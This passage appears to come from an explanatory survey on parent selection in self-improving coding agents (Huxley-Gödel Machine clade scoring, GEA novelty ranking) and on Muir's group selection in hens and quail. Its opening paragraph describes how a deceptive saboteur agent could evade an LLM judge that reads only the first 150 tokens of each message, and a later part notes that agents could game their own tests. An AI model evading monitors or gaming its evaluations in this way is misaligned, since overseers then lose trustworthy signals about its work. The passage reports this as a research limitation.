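They also warn that the result is not a security guarantee. The saboteurs had fixed instructions and did not try to deceive the judge, which read only about the first 150 tokens of each agent's message. A deceptive saboteur could keep the start of its message harmless and do its damage later, or write something that misled the judge. Per-agent credit addresses the bias of a shared score, but it adds any bias the judge has. CATS also has little protection against noise, because an advantage of only about −0.03 in the first step can be enough to delete a link permanently.

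### Judging agents by their descendants

Other systems create new agents as well as choosing among existing ones. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent rewrites its own program, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive of possible parents. Versions with higher test scores are more likely to become parents. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but it relies on tests instead of proofs.

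A high score is an imperfect guide to which agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call the difference the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. They propose selecting parents by the success of the whole clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and all its descendants. For agent a, the estimate is

CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

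where CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity.

Suppose agent P passes 6 of 10 tests and its children pass 12 of 30, while agent Q passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 21 of 30. P scores higher individually, 60% to 40%. But P's clade (P and its children) has passed 18 of 40 tests, or 45%, while Q's has passed 25 of 40, or 62.5%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) would usually choose Q as the next parent. The clade's pass rate also has about half the standard error of a single agent's, because it is based on four times as many tests.

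HGM chooses a clade by Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible success rate for each clade from a probability distribution based on the clade's passes and failures, then picks the clade with the highest draw. The clade with the best record therefore doesn't always win, and early in the search P would still be chosen about 6% of the time. The draw for an untested agent could be any rate between 0 and 1, so a new agent has a real chance of becoming a parent. As the budget runs out, the draws vary less, which shifts the search from exploration to the clades with the best records. HGM chooses which agent to test next with a separate draw based only on each agent's own record.

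The researchers checked how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For HGM, they left out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the measure didn't include the result it was predicting. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repairs, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for an earlier system called SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. With equal weights, HGM's lead was much smaller, at 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, HGM was well ahead with both weightings.

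All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks. After at most 800 tests, the best agent solved 56.7% with HGM, 53.3% with the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% with SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. HGM's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks, which is weak evidence. The saving in computation is clearer, since HGM used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, but some of it came from testing and rewriting agents in parallel. HGM also stops testing unpromising agents early, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting descendants.

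A longer search used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Some of that gain could reflect selection for those tasks. On tasks from a related benchmark the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

Crediting an agent for its descendants' results addresses bias when the agent's immediate score is a poor guide to its later value, and pooling the clade's tests also reduces noise. It doesn't address delay, because a new agent has no descendants and has to be judged on its own score. The estimate can also undervalue an agent with many poor children and one excellent one, because it averages over all the clade's tests. Wang and colleagues define the true CMP by the best agent a clade will produce, and prove that knowing this value would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine in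 their simplified setting. HGM narrows the gap between the estimate and the true CMP by giving more tests to agents that do well, so their results count for more in the average.

### Later self-improving systems

Several later systems change how far back credit goes or how much the search explores. *Beyond the Node* (2026) proposes giving less weight to more distant descendants. If each generation counted for 80% as much as the one before, a great-grandchild's tests would have about half the weight of the agent's own. This prevents a late, specialised success from giving a remote ancestor too much credit, but it also brings back some of the preference for quick results.

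*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) favours agents with high scores, but makes an agent less likely to be selected as it has more working children, however well those children score. HGM, by contrast, is more likely to choose a parent again if its children succeed. The agents in *Hyperagents* can rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, but in the main experiments they couldn't edit the tests or the rule for selecting parents, so no agent could improve its own chances by changing how the system measured it.

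Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe GEA, which ranks parents by

score × √novelty

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of its nearest neighbours in the archive. An agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.12, and one with a score of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.18. The weaker but more unusual agent therefore ranks higher. GEA picks the top two and lets each learn from the other's code changes and failures. It reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. Despite its name, GEA still selects agents individually. The group shares experience, and that sharing may explain the gain better than the selection rule does.

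Results from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also suggest that selection is only part of the problem. The method keeps HGM's rule for choosing parents but lets an agent compare its failures across tasks and study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. Its best agent raised a Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

These rules can work only if the tests distinguish good agents from bad ones. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) evolved the software around a fixed language model and found large gains on moderately difficult games, but none on NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability. Zhou also cites evidence that such software can overfit its tests and do no better than the original system given more computation for each task.

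### Muir's hens

An agent can also earn a high score in ways that harm its teammates' work. Poultry breeders had this problem with hens that laid well but pecked their cage mates, sometimes to death. In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Each cage held nine hens, according to a review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

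Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and most of that drop came by the third. The year's egg production per hen alive at the start of the year rose from 91 to 237. Longer survival accounted for most of this increase, since the average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169 and laid on 68% of those days instead of 52%.

Muir also kept an unselected line, but housed those hens one to a cage, and 9.1% of them died. The comparison shows that the selected hens had become about as safe in a group as unselected hens were alone. It doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in a group.

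*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later test that compared the group-selected hens with the unselected line and with a commercial line from the same stock. The commercial breeder had spent a further 20 years selecting hens for their productivity in single-bird cages. In cages of twelve, without beak trimming, mortality at 58 weeks was 20% for the group-selected hens, 54% for the unselected hens and 89% for the commercial hens.

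The commercial hens laid the most eggs when they lived alone, while the group-selected hens laid the most when they lived together. Egg-laying in a single cage was a biased measure of what a hen would add to a shared one. In terms of Price's rule, selection made the commercial line worse in groups because credit and true effect had a negative covariance. But the commercial line also differed in its breeding methods and number of generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting groups.

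Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days, using the same formula to choose the parents of both lines and putting 16 birds in every cage. The only difference was that one line shared cages with half-siblings and the other with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding cycle in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The formula uses relatives' weights to estimate a bird's breeding value, so a bird that injures its cage mates in a family cage lowers its own estimate.

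Breeders can also measure the harm directly. In a cage of n birds, the total effect of one bird's genes is

total effect = effect on itself + (n − 1) × average effect on each cage mate

If a hen in a cage of nine lays 20 extra eggs but makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer, her total effect is 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 eggs. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises another quail experiment, which compared the two kinds of credit. Selection on the total effect increased weight by 0.52 grams per hatch. Selection on a bird's effect on itself did not increase weight, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch.

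Group selection therefore addresses a bias in individual credit, which omits an agent's effect on others. It worked for hens, while score-only search failed in CATS, because a family of hens shares many genes and a successful family produces the next generation. The shared genes make the cage's result informative about each member. Score-only search assigned a temporary team's score to unrelated agents and then put them in different teams. Selecting whole teams and keeping their members together would be closer to what Muir did.

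Selecting whole groups reduces diversity, because keeping or rejecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from and so increases inbreeding. It also provides less information, since a pool of 100 agents in teams of ten yields only ten scores per round. Muir and colleagues estimated that pure group selection would produce the fastest gains in their quail, but that giving the group's result only 20% of the weight would do nearly as well and cause less inbreeding.
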